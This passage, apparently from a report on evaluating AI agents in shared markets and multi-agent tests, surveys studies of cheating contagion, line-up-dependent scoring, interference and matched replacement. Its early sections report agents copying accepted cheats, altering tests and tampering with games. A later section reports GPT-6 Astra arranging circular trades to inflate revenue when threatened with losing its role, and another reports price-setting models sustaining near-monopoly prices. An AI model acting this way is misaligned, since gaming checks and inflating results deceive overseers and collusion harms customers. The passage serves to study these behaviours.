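In Vaid's tasks, no honest program could pass, so u₀ was zero and every accepted program in the record was a cheat. This is an extreme case, so we can't assume that the 94% applies to projects where honest work usually succeeds. The DeepMind run falls between the two, because the agents had solved about half the problems honestly before the exploit appeared, and the rest were probably harder.

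We also learn more from both studies about how cheating spreads than about how often it starts. Hu and colleagues trained their sources to cheat, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. In the experiments where Vaid did not, 133 of 408 team members cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, but they had read the sentence about acceptance. At DeepMind, one agent in a hundred found the flaw within an hour, which was enough for the exploit to spread.

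### Imitation and incentives

An agent may cheat after another agent does because it has learned how, or because it now expects a higher reward from cheating or a lower one from honest work. Vaid's experiments can separate some of these causes, because each agent worked on its own copy of the problem and lost nothing when a teammate cheated.

Showing lone agents anonymous, unlabeled code that contained a working cheat raised their rate of cheating from 7% to 20%. The sentence about acceptance, which states the incentive but shows no method, raised it to 44%. Seeing six teammates' honest programs fail, which also showed no method, raised cheating from zero to 14%. Incentives therefore seem to affect this model more than seeing a method does, but they do not fully explain its behavior. When the record also included an audit that reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell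 from 96% but was still 68%.

An example of an exploit may have little effect on other agents if it doesn't include working code. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash software repair tasks with one test that no correct repair could pass. In 53 runs, agents read that a peer had altered the test and gone unpunished, and none of them altered it. In most of these runs, the instructions told agents not to treat a peer's behavior as permission, but the result was the same in the 16 runs without that line. However, a forged message granting permission led Sol to alter the test in 2 of 7 runs when it had convenient editing tools.

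Sol was also among the models that copied accepted cheats in Vaid's experiments. The results may differ because Vaid's agents saw finished code that the system had accepted, whereas Zhang's read a sentence about a cruder violation. Zhang's experiment had no more than seven runs of each model in each condition, which is enough to rule out copying on the scale that Vaid found, but not a smaller effect.

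News about punishment affects agents even when it doesn't teach them how to break a rule. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models choose suppliers for a company. Complying with an environmental regulation meant choosing a certified supplier, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Any agent can see how to break such a rule, so hearing about a peer can change only what the agent expects to happen or what it considers normal. When the fine was small and unlikely, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 8% of the time, but this rose to 92% after it read that another company had been fined. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share rose from 12% to 80%. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance significantly in only two of the twelve models.

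These agents responded to a penalty much more strongly than Vaid's agents did. They could always choose a certified supplier and finish the task within the rules, whereas Vaid's had no honest way to pass.

Gerson and Aditya tested agents with no other agents present and varied only how many points the agents had to spend to get help honestly. The agents played a large version of tic-tac-toe against a strong program, gaining 10 points for a win and losing one for a loss. They could buy hints, which the rules allowed, or cheat by tampering with the game. In twenty runs at each setting, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro cheated more as hints required more points. At 11 points per hint, winning after buying one left an agent no better off than losing without any, and the agents almost never bought one.

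An exploit can therefore push other agents toward cheating just by making honest work less rewarding, which is what DeepMind's converts described. The parallel is incomplete. A more expensive hint did not change what the players could gain by cheating, whereas each false proof at DeepMind also left fewer problems for the next cheater. An agent also has to notice that honest work is no longer worthwhile. The 62 unaware agents lost the same problems as the converts and kept writing honest proofs.

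## Why a score depends on who else takes part

DeepMind's honest agents worked as well as before once others began to cheat, but they earned less credit because of the agents around them.

In a shared environment, a score belongs to an agent in a particular line-up, not to the agent alone. Write u(x, o) for what agent x earns in a given position when the other participants are o. A test with one line-up measures u(x, o) for a single o. A leaderboard that gives x one overall number has to combine many such results, usually as a weighted average:

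S(x) = Σ w(o) u(x, o)

The weights w(o) add up to 1 and determine how much each set of opponents counts. If x earns more than y against every possible o, x ranks higher whatever the weights are. On the sandwich street, charging $3.80 for a day beat charging $4 in this way. Otherwise, the ranking can depend on the weights, which somebody has to choose.

### Three agents in a circle

Suppose agent A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. If each plays the others once, all three win half their matches. Then someone adds an exact copy of B, which draws with the original.

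| | Average score, one B | Average score, two Bs | Elo, one B | Elo, two Bs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 67% | 1500 | 1592 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 1500 | 1500 |
| C | 50% | 33% | 1500 | 1408 |

A rises and C falls, although neither plays any differently. With ten copies of B, A would average 91% and C 9%.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, don't solve the problem. If one player's rating is d points above another's, Elo predicts that it wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(–d/400)). Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show that the ratings settle where each player's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. With two Bs, A wins two of its three matches, and its rating of 1592 predicts 0.63 + 0.63 + 0.74 = 2 wins. The total is right, but Elo gives A a 0.74 chance of beating C, which A never beats.

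Real programs can form such circles too. In the results that Balduzzi and colleagues examined, one version of the Go program AlphaGo beat a second in 70% of games, the second always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first in 60% of games. Elo ratings based on eight programs predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings.

### Solving a table of line-ups

One way to choose the weights is to ask which opponents an agent would meet if everyone chose their agents well. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey a method for working this out by simulation:

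1. Pick a limited set of policies, such as the AI models that a company might use.
2. Run the environment many times with each combination of policies, and average what each policy earned.
3. Treat these averages as the payoff table of a game in which every participant picks a policy, and find its Nash equilibrium.
4. Add new policies, especially ones that might beat the equilibrium, and repeat.

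Wellman and colleagues simulated auctions in which three bidders compete for three goods sold one after another. Each bidder bids a fixed share of what the next good would add to the value of the goods it already has. Their simulation ran each combination of shares 10,000 times. The table shows what one bidder earns when the other two bid the same share.

| The other two bid | Bidding 30% earns | Bidding 50% earns | Bidding 70% earns |
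|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 50% | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 70% | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

The best bid is 50% against two high bidders and 30% against two low ones. All three bidding 30% is the only equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. An evaluator can score each policy by its regret, which is how much less it earns than the best response when the others play the equilibrium. The regret is zero for bidding 30%, 7.3 for bidding 50% and 22.6 for bidding 70%.

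The main drawback is that the number of line-ups to simulate grows quickly. Three policies and three interchangeable bidders need only ten line-ups, but ten policies and five bidders need 2,002. The equilibrium also covers only the policies in the table, so it can stop being an equilibrium when a new policy is added.

Some games have several equilibria, and the same policy can score very differently depending on which one the other players follow. Wellman and colleagues describe two people who want to attend a concert together but disagree about whether to hear Bach or Stravinsky. The game has one equilibrium where both choose Bach and another where both choose Stravinsky. If the person who prefers Bach always chooses it, they earn 3 when the other person also chooses Bach and 0 when the other person chooses Stravinsky.

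### Ratings that ignore copies

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging so that adding copies of an agent would not affect the ratings. The method uses a game in which two players each pick one of the competing agents to play for them. It finds the equilibrium of this game and rates every agent by its average result against the equilibrium mix of agents.

In the circle, the equilibrium is to pick A, B and C a third of the time each. A scores 1/2 against itself, 1 against B and 0 against C, so its rating is 50%. B and C get the same rating. If a second B enters, the two Bs share B's third. Many splits are possible, so Nash averaging uses the most even one, a sixth each. A still meets a B a third of the time, so its rating stays at 50%.

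The method can also rate agents on tasks, with one player choosing the agent and the other choosing the task. On a set of Atari video games, it rated human players equal to the best programs of 2018.

However, the equilibrium can leave out most of the evidence. If one agent usually beats each of the others, the equilibrium consists of that agent alone, and every other agent's rating depends only on its results against that agent. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises the same concern about tasks, and adds that evaluators cannot make an important task count for more if their method ignores copies.

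*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes one alternative, which treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents. Some voting rules also resist copies, but a ranking doesn't record how much an agent won by.

Nash averaging works only for two players with exactly opposed interests, which rules out most markets. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the resistance to copies to any number of players and any payoffs. The method considers joint plans that assign a policy to every player, possibly at random. For each policy x, it calculates how much a player would gain on average by ignoring the plan and always using x. It then finds the plan that makes the largest of these gains as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. The gain that remains for x is its rating, which is never above zero.

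In the one-day price table for the sandwich street, the resulting plan is for both machines to charge $3.80, so charging $3.80 gets a rating of 0. Charging $4 gets –$10, because a machine that charges $4 while the other charges $3.80 earns $30 instead of $40. But both sellers would earn more if both charged $4. Ratings of this kind measure how well a policy does among self-interested opponents, so a policy can get a low rating even if all the players would benefit from all using it.

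### Choosing the other agents in advance

Evaluators can also choose which agents an agent will meet. Melting Pot, a set of tests that DeepMind released in 2021, does this for agents that learn by trial and error. It places a "focal" group of the agents under test among background agents that they never met in training, and scores the focal group's average payoff. This shows whether the agents can deal with strangers and not just their training partners. The score still depends on which background agents the designers built, since a cooperative group will do better among agents that return favors than among agents that exploit it.

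*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with language models. Six agents run two farms, two coffee roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days, each trying to maximize its own net income. The model under test runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms. In this setting, another instance of Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, $15,925, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $14,369 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $5,577.

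Sugiura and colleagues tested how much the score depends on who else takes part by running 30-day versions in which they changed either the background model or the tested model's position. The table gives average net income over three runs.

| Model | Roaster, Sonnet background | Roaster, Qwen background | Farmer, Sonnet background | Retailer, Sonnet background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $4,324 | $7,920 | $2,342 | $6,975 |
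| GPT-6 Astra | $3,046 | $7,437 | $1,507 | $8,367 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1,854 | $3,456 | $2,552 | $6,423 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $1,122 | $1,168 | $1,465 | $2,369 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $740 | $783 | $1,199 | $3,608 |

The roasters ranked in the same order when the weaker Qwen3.8-Flash ran the other firms, which makes it less likely that Sonnet came first only because it was trading with copies of itself. But Astra earned more than twice as much against Qwen, while Gemini and Kimi earned hardly any more. Stronger models seem to benefit more from weak opponents, so the size of a lead is hard to interpret without knowing which models ran the other firms.

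The ranking changed with the position. Astra was the best retailer and Opus the best farmer, although Opus's lead of $210 over Sonnet was much smaller than the variation between runs.

The number of firms may matter as well. Sonnet offered farmers 15% less than their asking price on average, and the farmers gradually lowered their prices. They had only two roasters to sell to, and Sugiura and colleagues expect such tactics to work less well in a market with more buyers.

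Running every possible line-up would avoid relying on one background model, but it is hardly affordable here. Eight models can fill the two seats in each role in 36 ways, so the three roles allow 36³ = 46,656 line-ups. At an average of $124 per 90-day run, running each once would cost about $5.8 million.

Which agents take part can also determine whether a test uncovers misconduct. In another experiment, Sugiura and colleagues told both roasters to reach $20,000 in revenue within 30 days or lose their role. GPT-6 Astra ran one of them and tried to arrange circular trades, in which the two roasters sold each other coffee at about $1,000 a kilogram so both could book the revenue. Such trades took place in all three runs against another Astra, all three against Kimi K3.1 Pro, two of three against Gemini 3.8 Flash and none against Claude Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet refused a proposal Astra made on the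 first day. An evaluator who tested Astra only against Sonnet and counted completed trades would have missed Astra's willingness to inflate revenue.

### Four sellers from four companies

*CoffeeBench* changes the whole background at once, while *Who Leads and Who Collects* mixes models within a market and measures what each one earns. In each run, four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. The sellers used small, cheap models with reasoning at the lowest available setting: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. The experiment covered eleven line-ups, with 20 runs of each. In four line-ups, all the sellers used the same model; in six, two sellers used one model and two used another; and in one, each seller used a different model.

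The table shows each model's average profit over the last 50 rounds, on a scale where 0% is the equilibrium profit and 100% is the monopoly profit.

| Model | Only its own kind | With Gemini | With Claude | With DeepSeek | With GPT | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | – | 88% | 59% | 52% | 9% |
| Claude | 79% | 95% | – | 27% | 25% | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 24% | 87% | 39% | – | 26% | 12% |
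| GPT | –15% | 17% | –32% | –48% | – | –29% |

These percentages are shares of the gap between the equilibrium profit and the monopoly profit. The equilibrium profit is about 41% of the monopoly profit, so Claude's 79% means it earned about 88% of what a monopoly would.

A test in which each model shared a market only with copies of itself would have ranked Claude far above DeepSeek, but DeepSeek earned more when the two shared a market. Depending on their rivals, DeepSeek scored from 12% to 87% and Claude from 16% to 95%.

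The models' ranking changed with the participants even though the pairwise results did not form a circle. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek out-earned the other three models, Claude out-earned Gemini and GPT, and Gemini out-earned GPT. This order differed from the order among copies. With all four models present, Claude finished slightly ahead of DeepSeek.

These differences come mostly from the first rounds. Gemini always opened at a price of 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which these two models largely stopped responding to rivals. When a rival newly undercut them, Gemini lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time and Claude only 18%. In the markets that Gemini shared with DeepSeek, Gemini's price averaged 1.85 and DeepSeek's 1.79. Gemini's high opening price kept prices in the market high, and DeepSeek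 took sales from Gemini by charging six cents less on average. Bichler and colleagues also saw language models try to raise their competitors' prices when agents with different set-ups shared a market.

GPT's low scores have another cause. When GPT agents competed with each other, their prices drifted to an average of 2.62, so high that many customers bought nothing. GPT's losses therefore don't show how hard it competes.

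The profit gap between the two models was statistically significant in all six pairs. There is less evidence on whether mixing models makes a market more competitive. Mixed markets averaged 31% and uniform ones 40%, but that difference could be due to chance, and markets with both Gemini and Claude reached 92%. The experiment used a single prompt, and larger models with more reasoning may well respond to an undercut more often.

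### Worse deals that people didn't notice

A person may not find out that their agent did badly against stronger ones. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees for a week. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to trade and at what prices, and after that nobody could intervene. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

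Many items sold in more than one version of the experiment, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. It estimates that an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

These two effects nearly cancel, so if both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the estimated price rises by only 23 cents. A seller with Opus has an advantage over a buyer with Haiku, but loses most of it if the buyer also switches to Opus. On price, Opus's score in a mixed market therefore mainly measures how much its user gains at the other side's expense. Opus users also completed about two more deals each, which may have created some additional value.

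Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people were represented by Haiku in one mixed market and by Opus in the other. When they later saw the results, 17 preferred what Opus had bought and sold for them and 11 preferred what Haiku had. This sample is too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. The price estimates are also uncertain, because Opus agents may have found better trading partners as well as bargained harder.

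### A model that nobody uses

An agent can affect the others' payoffs without taking part. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) studies what happens when a new model becomes available and a regulator adjusts the rules in response.

The data come from GLEE, a collection of 80,100 games between 13 language models from 2024 and early 2025. In some games the models divided a sum of money, in others they negotiated a sale, and in others a seller tried to persuade a buyer. The rules varied in what each side knew about the other, which messages the models could send and, in most cases, how long the game lasted.

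Shapira and colleagues imagine two people who each choose a model to act for them. For every set of rules, the GLEE results give a table of what each pair of models earns, like those in Wellman and colleagues' survey. The researchers compute the equilibria of each table. A regulator then picks the rules whose equilibria are, on average, the fairest or most efficient.

In the main example, Alice and Bob take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value with each round of delay. The fairness score is 1 – 4(p – 0.5)², where p is Alice's share, so an even split scores 1. Four models are available at first, and then Alice releases a fifth, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which both players can use.

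| | Alice uses | Bob uses | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| After it, old rules | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
| After it, new rules | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

Under the old rules, neither side knows how much the other loses from delay. If the regulator kept these rules, Alice would switch to Gemini 1.5 Pro and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore changes the rules so that both sides know this, which brings fairness back up to 0.990. Under the new rules, neither Alice nor Bob wants to use Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Alice ends up with more than before the release and Bob with less.

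Shapira and colleagues call a model's release a "Poisoned Apple" if the regulator changes the rules, one side gains while the other loses, and nobody uses the new model in equilibrium. To measure how common this is, they took every possible set of two to twelve of the 13 models and added each missing model in turn. This gave 53,079 comparisons for each type of game and each of the regulator's two goals. Of the releases that helped one side and hurt the other, up to about three in ten were Poisoned Apples. The regulator's old rules were no longer the best choice after 43% to 53% of all releases.

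Letting the regulator ban a model might seem to solve the problem. In the example, a ban on Gemini 1.5 Pro would bring back the original outcome. Across all the comparisons, however, the power to ban one model made Poisoned Apples a larger share of the releases that moved payoffs in opposite directions:

| Type of game and regulator's goal | No bans | Up to one ban |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a sum, fairness | 25.0% | 40.6% |
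| Negotiating a sale, fairness | 12.8% | 23.3% |
| Persuading a buyer, efficiency | 18.3% | 35.7% |

Before the new model is released, the regulator may already be using its ban on an older one. After the release, its best option may be to ban a third model and change the rules, instead of banning the new one. As the regulator gets more bans, the share eventually falls in most cases, because the regulator can remove more of the models that would cause trouble.

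The results show that the effect can arise among real language models, but the percentages are less certain than the number of comparisons suggests, because all the comparisons reuse the same 13 models. The tables are also based on an average of only about 17 games for each pair of models under each set of rules. In the example, the regulator changes the rules to gain 0.014 in fairness, which could easily be noise with so few games.

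The analysis also assumes that Alice and Bob always reach an equilibrium, and that the regulator knows all the payoffs and revises the rules after every release. Real regulators move more slowly, which would prevent some Poisoned Apples but would not necessarily protect people in Bob's position, since Bob would get only 0.40 under the old rules.

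## Measuring one agent's effect on the others

Agents can raise or lower one another's scores. Testing a new agent by giving it to some participants and comparing them with the rest can therefore give very misleading results in a shared market.

Suppose ten sellers share a market with 100 sales a day, and each sells ten. Five of them switch to a better agent. They now sell 12 each and the other five sell 8 each, so the new agent seems to raise sales by half. But when the other five switch too, every seller goes back to selling ten.

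The table extends the example to other numbers of switchers. It assumes that customers are always one and a half times as likely to pick a seller with the better agent as a seller without it.

| Sellers with the better agent | Sales of each seller with it | Sales of each seller without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10.0 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 9 | 10.3 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | – |

When only some sellers in a market have the better agent, they sell 50% more than the rest. But the first seller to switch gains 4.3 sales, the last gains 3.1, and if all ten switch, they gain nothing. Statisticians call it interference when one participant's treatment (here, the better agent) affects another's outcome. An ordinary experiment assumes no interference, so it uses the untreated sellers' sales to estimate what the treated sellers would have sold without the better agent. In this market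 that estimate is too low, because the untreated sellers have lost customers to the treated ones.

*Price Experimentation* (Dhaouadi, Johari and colleagues, 2023) shows that the comparison can even get the direction of an effect wrong. If one machine on the sandwich street tries a price of $3.80, it earns $26 more that day than the other, so the lower price looks better. But if both adopt it, each earns $10 less than before.

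Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, measured the error on Airbnb, which charged some hosts higher fees and left other hosts' fees unchanged. The researchers grouped similar listings into clusters. They randomly assigned fees to individual listings in a quarter of the clusters and to whole clusters in the rest. The comparison between individual listings suggested that higher fees reduced bookings by 0.345 per listing. The comparison between whole clusters gave an estimate about 20% smaller, or roughly 0.277. Some guests who avoided a listing with a higher fee probably booked a nearby one whose fee hadn't changed, which widened the gap between the two. The full error may be larger, since guests can also move between clusters.

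Only 21.3% of the hosts viewed even one listing page in their own area in a month, so most of the interference probably came from competition for guests rather than from hosts watching one another. AI agents can check their rivals' prices every day, so they can also interfere with one another by reacting to those prices.

### Comparing exposures

One answer is to record more about each participant than its own treatment. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) does this with an exposure mapping, a function f(z, θ_i). Its inputs are z, the full list of who received which treatment, and θ_i, traits of participant i such as who its neighbors are. It returns i's exposure, which is everything about the treatments that matters for i. For the ten sellers, a seller's exposure is whether it has the better agent and how many of its rivals do.

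The mapping is correct if a participant's outcome is always the same under the same exposure. The average effect of exposure d compared with exposure e is then

τ(d, e) = (1/N) Σ [y_i(d) – y_i(e)]

where y_i(d) is participant i's outcome under d and N is the number of participants. Let d be "has the old agent, and one rival has the better one" and e be "nobody has the better one". The effect is 9.5 – 10 = –0.5 sales, which is the externality of the first switch on each of the other sellers.

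An experimenter can't observe the same agent under both exposures at once, so the estimate has to compare different agents. Their chances of exposure depend on how many neighbors they have. If a coin toss decides each agent's treatment, an agent with one neighbor has a treated neighbor half the time, and an agent with six neighbors has at least one 98% of the time. Well-connected agents would therefore be overrepresented in the exposed group. Aronow and Samii correct for this by weighting each observation by one divided by the probability of its exposure, which the experimenter can calculate from the design.

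The correction requires that chance, not the agents, determine the exposures. In Vaid's networks, most of the cheating neighbors had themselves decided to cheat, so the correction could not isolate how much of the difference between agents with and without such a neighbor the neighbor caused.

Evaluators also have to choose the exposure mapping. If the exposure is just a participant's own treatment, the method assumes there is no interference. If every possible list of treatments counts as a separate exposure, no two lists share an exposure, so there is nothing to average. Hudgens and Halloran took a middle course in 2008 by allowing interference within groups but not between them, which suits villages or schools that have little to do with one another. If the chosen mapping leaves out a real connection, such as a supplier that two groups share, the standard guarantees no longer hold. *Causal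 inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) addresses this problem. In a market where eight different agents all compete with one another, a realistic mapping might need a separate exposure for every line-up.

### Changing the whole market at once

If customers rarely leave their own market, an evaluator can give the new agent to every seller in some markets and to none in others. In the example, both groups of markets have ten sales per seller, so the comparison correctly finds no gain. Economists also vary the share of people treated from one area to the next to measure displacement. The textbook chapter *Interference and Spillover Effects* covers this design. Markets with zero, one, five, nine and ten switchers would fill in the whole table.

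The drawback is that a market of ten sellers provides little more information than a single observation. Holtz and colleagues also report that assigning fees by cluster substantially reduced statistical power.

An evaluator with only one market can switch the whole market back and forth between two policies. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new way of setting fares. If only some drivers get the new fares, their behavior affects the other drivers' business. The company therefore decides at random, perhaps every hour or two, which fares apply to the whole city.

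A switchback experiment works only if the effects of one period fade before the experimenter measures the next. Bojinov and colleagues cite evidence that the effect of surge pricing on a ride-hailing platform usually fades within one or two hours. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) finds that, under its model of such carryover, the error of a standard switchback shrinks no faster than the cube root of its length grows, so halving the error takes at least eight times as long. Discarding the observations just after each switch helps considerably. But *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) notes that a long experiment is reliable only if the market itself hardly changes while it runs.

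Carryover can reverse the result when agents change their environment. When A cut its price for one day on the sandwich street, B earned $30 that day and lost $20 the next. In a switchback analysis that ignored carryover, the price cut would appear to have raised B's daily profit by $50, when it had actually cost B $90. Discarding observations doesn't help if a firm goes bankrupt during a trial, because the firm will still be bankrupt after the switch.

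### The same market with a different agent

An evaluator can avoid carryover in a simulation by restarting it. In matched replacement, the evaluator runs the same environment twice, once with a given agent and once with a reference policy in its place, and compares every participant's results. Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) apply this method in *CEO Arena*, a simulated market in which eight firms compete for 500 days.

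Each firm starts with $500,000 in cash and stock worth $16,000 in a liquidation. The firms sell three products to three groups of customers, who can also buy nothing. Every seven days, the agents can change their prices, stock targets, advertising, product development, customer service and capacity. Some investments pay off slowly, and the largest research projects typically take 150 days. Agents can see public prices but not their rivals' accounts, and they cannot send one another messages. They begin each week with an empty conversation and any notes they have kept. A firm's final Score is its cash plus the liquidation value of its stock, minus the $516,000 it started with.

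In the reference line-up, eight different language models each run one firm. In each of eight other line-ups, a simple program called Rule takes over one model's firm and keeps its prices and stock targets fixed regardless of what rivals do. Yan and colleagues ran all nine line-ups with three seeds, which are numbers that determine the simulation's random events, such as swings in demand, for a total of 27 runs.

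Let S_i be firm i's Score when model B takes part, and S_i′ its Score when Rule runs B's firm. The total Score of the market changes by Σ S_i – Σ S_i′. Separating B's own firm from the seven others gives

Σ S_i – Σ S_i′ = (S_B – S_B′) + Σ (S_A – S_A′)

where the last sum covers the seven rivals A. In words, the market change equals the private change plus the sum of the changes for the rivals. The equation is always true, because it only regroups the terms of one sum.

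Matched replacement avoids the mistake in the ten-seller example because it compares two whole markets instead of using B's rivals as an untreated group. The rivals are the same models with the same instructions in both runs, but they can react to whichever agent runs B's firm, and the result includes those reactions.

The table shows the average changes over the three seeds, in thousands of dollars. The last column counts the seeds in which the market as a whole did better with the model than with Rule.

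| Model | Private change | Seven rivals together | Market change | Seeds with a market gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +116 | +350 | +467 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +132 | –221 | –90 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +23 | +134 | +157 | 2 of 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +14 | –98 | –84 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | –53 | +109 | +56 | 2 of 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | –55 | –518 | –573 | 0 of 3 |
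| Claude Sonnet 5 | –327 | –131 | –458 | 0 of 3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | –460 | –180 | –640 | 0 of 3 |

Sol gained slightly more for its own firm than Astra did, but Sol's rivals lost $221,000 while Astra's gained $350,000. An evaluation based only on each model's own profit would rate the two about equally.

The market can lose money overall even when the market change is positive. In the reference line-up, the eight firms' combined loss averaged about $989,000. With Rule in Astra's place, it averaged about $1.46 million. The models at the bottom of the table lost money that their rivals didn't gain, which is possible because much of a firm's spending goes to suppliers, advertising and research. Sonnet's result also partly reflects its failure to submit a valid decision in time in 24% of its decision periods, which left its firm running on the old settings.

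### Why Astra and Sol might affect rivals differently

Astra ran a lean firm, repeatedly reducing its stock and canceling unneeded capacity, and spent an average of $36,000 on marketing per run. Sol spent $82,000 and competed harder for customers. Astra attracted 6,200 to 7,200 more consumer orders per run than Rule did in the same position, and Sol attracted 13,000 to 16,400 more.

The rivals' accounts show how this affected them, again as averages in thousands of dollars.

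| | Change in rivals' revenue | Change in rivals' spending | Change in rivals' Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Astra instead of Rule | –437 | –793 | +350 |
| With Sol instead of Rule | –1,066 | –882 | –221 |

Changes in leftover stock account for the small remaining differences. On average, Astra's rivals also lost revenue, but they ended up better off because they cut their spending by more than they lost. With Sol in the market, the savings were smaller than the lost revenue.

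Yan and colleagues propose that Sol put more competitive pressure on its rivals and that rivals adjusted their spending more favorably alongside Astra. They present this as a hypothesis because the accounts don't establish what caused the changes. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash spent $150,000 to $320,000 less on innovation in each seed when Astra was present, but this doesn't establish that Astra caused the reduction. The pattern also varied. In one of the three seeds, Astra's rivals earned more revenue and spent more than they did with Rule. A direct test would fix Flash's innovation budget in both runs and check whether Astra's apparent benefit to Flash disappears.

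One pair of firms shows how an effect can come from the scoring. In one seed, Doubao scored $151,000 less when DeepSeek V4 Pro was in the market than when Rule replaced it. Nearly all of the difference in Score was the value of unsold stock, although Doubao's notes also mention matching Pro's prices, which might explain a loss. In the run with Rule, Doubao spent $469,000 on stock in a single day and went bankrupt on day 110, with less than a dollar of debt and unsold stock that counted for about $152,000. With Pro in the market, Doubao survived until day 304 but had almost no stock left. The measure therefore counted Pro's presence as harmful to Doubao, even though Doubao stayed in business 194 days longer.

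### How far the results hold up

Each of the eight models can affect seven rivals, so there are 56 directed effects, such as Sol's on Sonnet. These effects can be partly indirect, since Sol may hurt Sonnet by provoking a third firm to cut its prices.

To check whether the effects were stable, Yan and colleagues ran all nine line-ups twice more with one of the seeds, which gave five results per pair. Only four pairs had an average effect larger in size than the standard deviation of their five results, a measure of how widely the results vary. Astra had a positive effect on each of the two DeepSeek models, Sol had a negative effect on Sonnet, and Pro had a negative effect on Doubao.

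Chance alone would produce about as many. If there were no real effects and the results were normally distributed, a pair would pass about 9% of the time, so about five of the 56 would pass. This estimate is rough because three of the five results share a seed, but it suggests that the four pairs are weak evidence of lasting relationships between particular models. The largest average effect in the main runs, Qwen's gain of $346,000 for Pro, was not among the four. With the same seed, the effect was +$112,000, –$100,000 and +$79,000.

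The seed doesn't fix what the models write, so repeating a run can lead to a quite different market. Adding up the directed effects for Astra and Sol gives their total effect on rivals in each of the five comparisons, in thousands of dollars:

| | Seed 11 | Seed 11, first repeat | Seed 11, second repeat | Seed 29 | Seed 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | +366 | –168 | +313 | +519 | +167 |
| Sol | –333 | –347 | –320 | +197 | –528 |

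Both models' totals had the same sign in four of five comparisons. The totals look more consistent than most of the directed effects, but neither would pass the test Yan and colleagues used for pairs. Three seeds are few for effects that vary this much.

The results also depend on the reference policy. In further runs with seed 11, Yan and colleagues replaced each model with a policy called No Action, which keeps the firm's initial settings throughout. These settings include no advertising and higher stock targets than Rule's. The table compares the two references for the three most profitable models, in thousands of dollars.

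| Model | Rivals' change, against Rule | Rivals' change, against No Action | Market change, against Rule | Market change, against No Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +170 | –152 | +299 | +77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | –333 | –354 | –188 | –108 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +68 | –500 | +102 | –368 |

The market change kept its sign for seven of the eight models, which Yan and colleagues take as support for the overall pattern. The total effect on rivals kept its sign for only five, and 33 of the 56 directed effects kept theirs, compared with the 28 expected by chance. Both sets of comparisons also use the same three runs of the reference line-up. If the firms happened to do badly in those runs, every model would look worse against both references, which would make the signs agree more often.

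Astra's rivals therefore did better next to Astra than next to Rule, but worse than they did next to a firm that did nothing. An evaluator has to choose the reference policy that fits the decision, such as the software a company would otherwise use.

### Buyers are missing from the total

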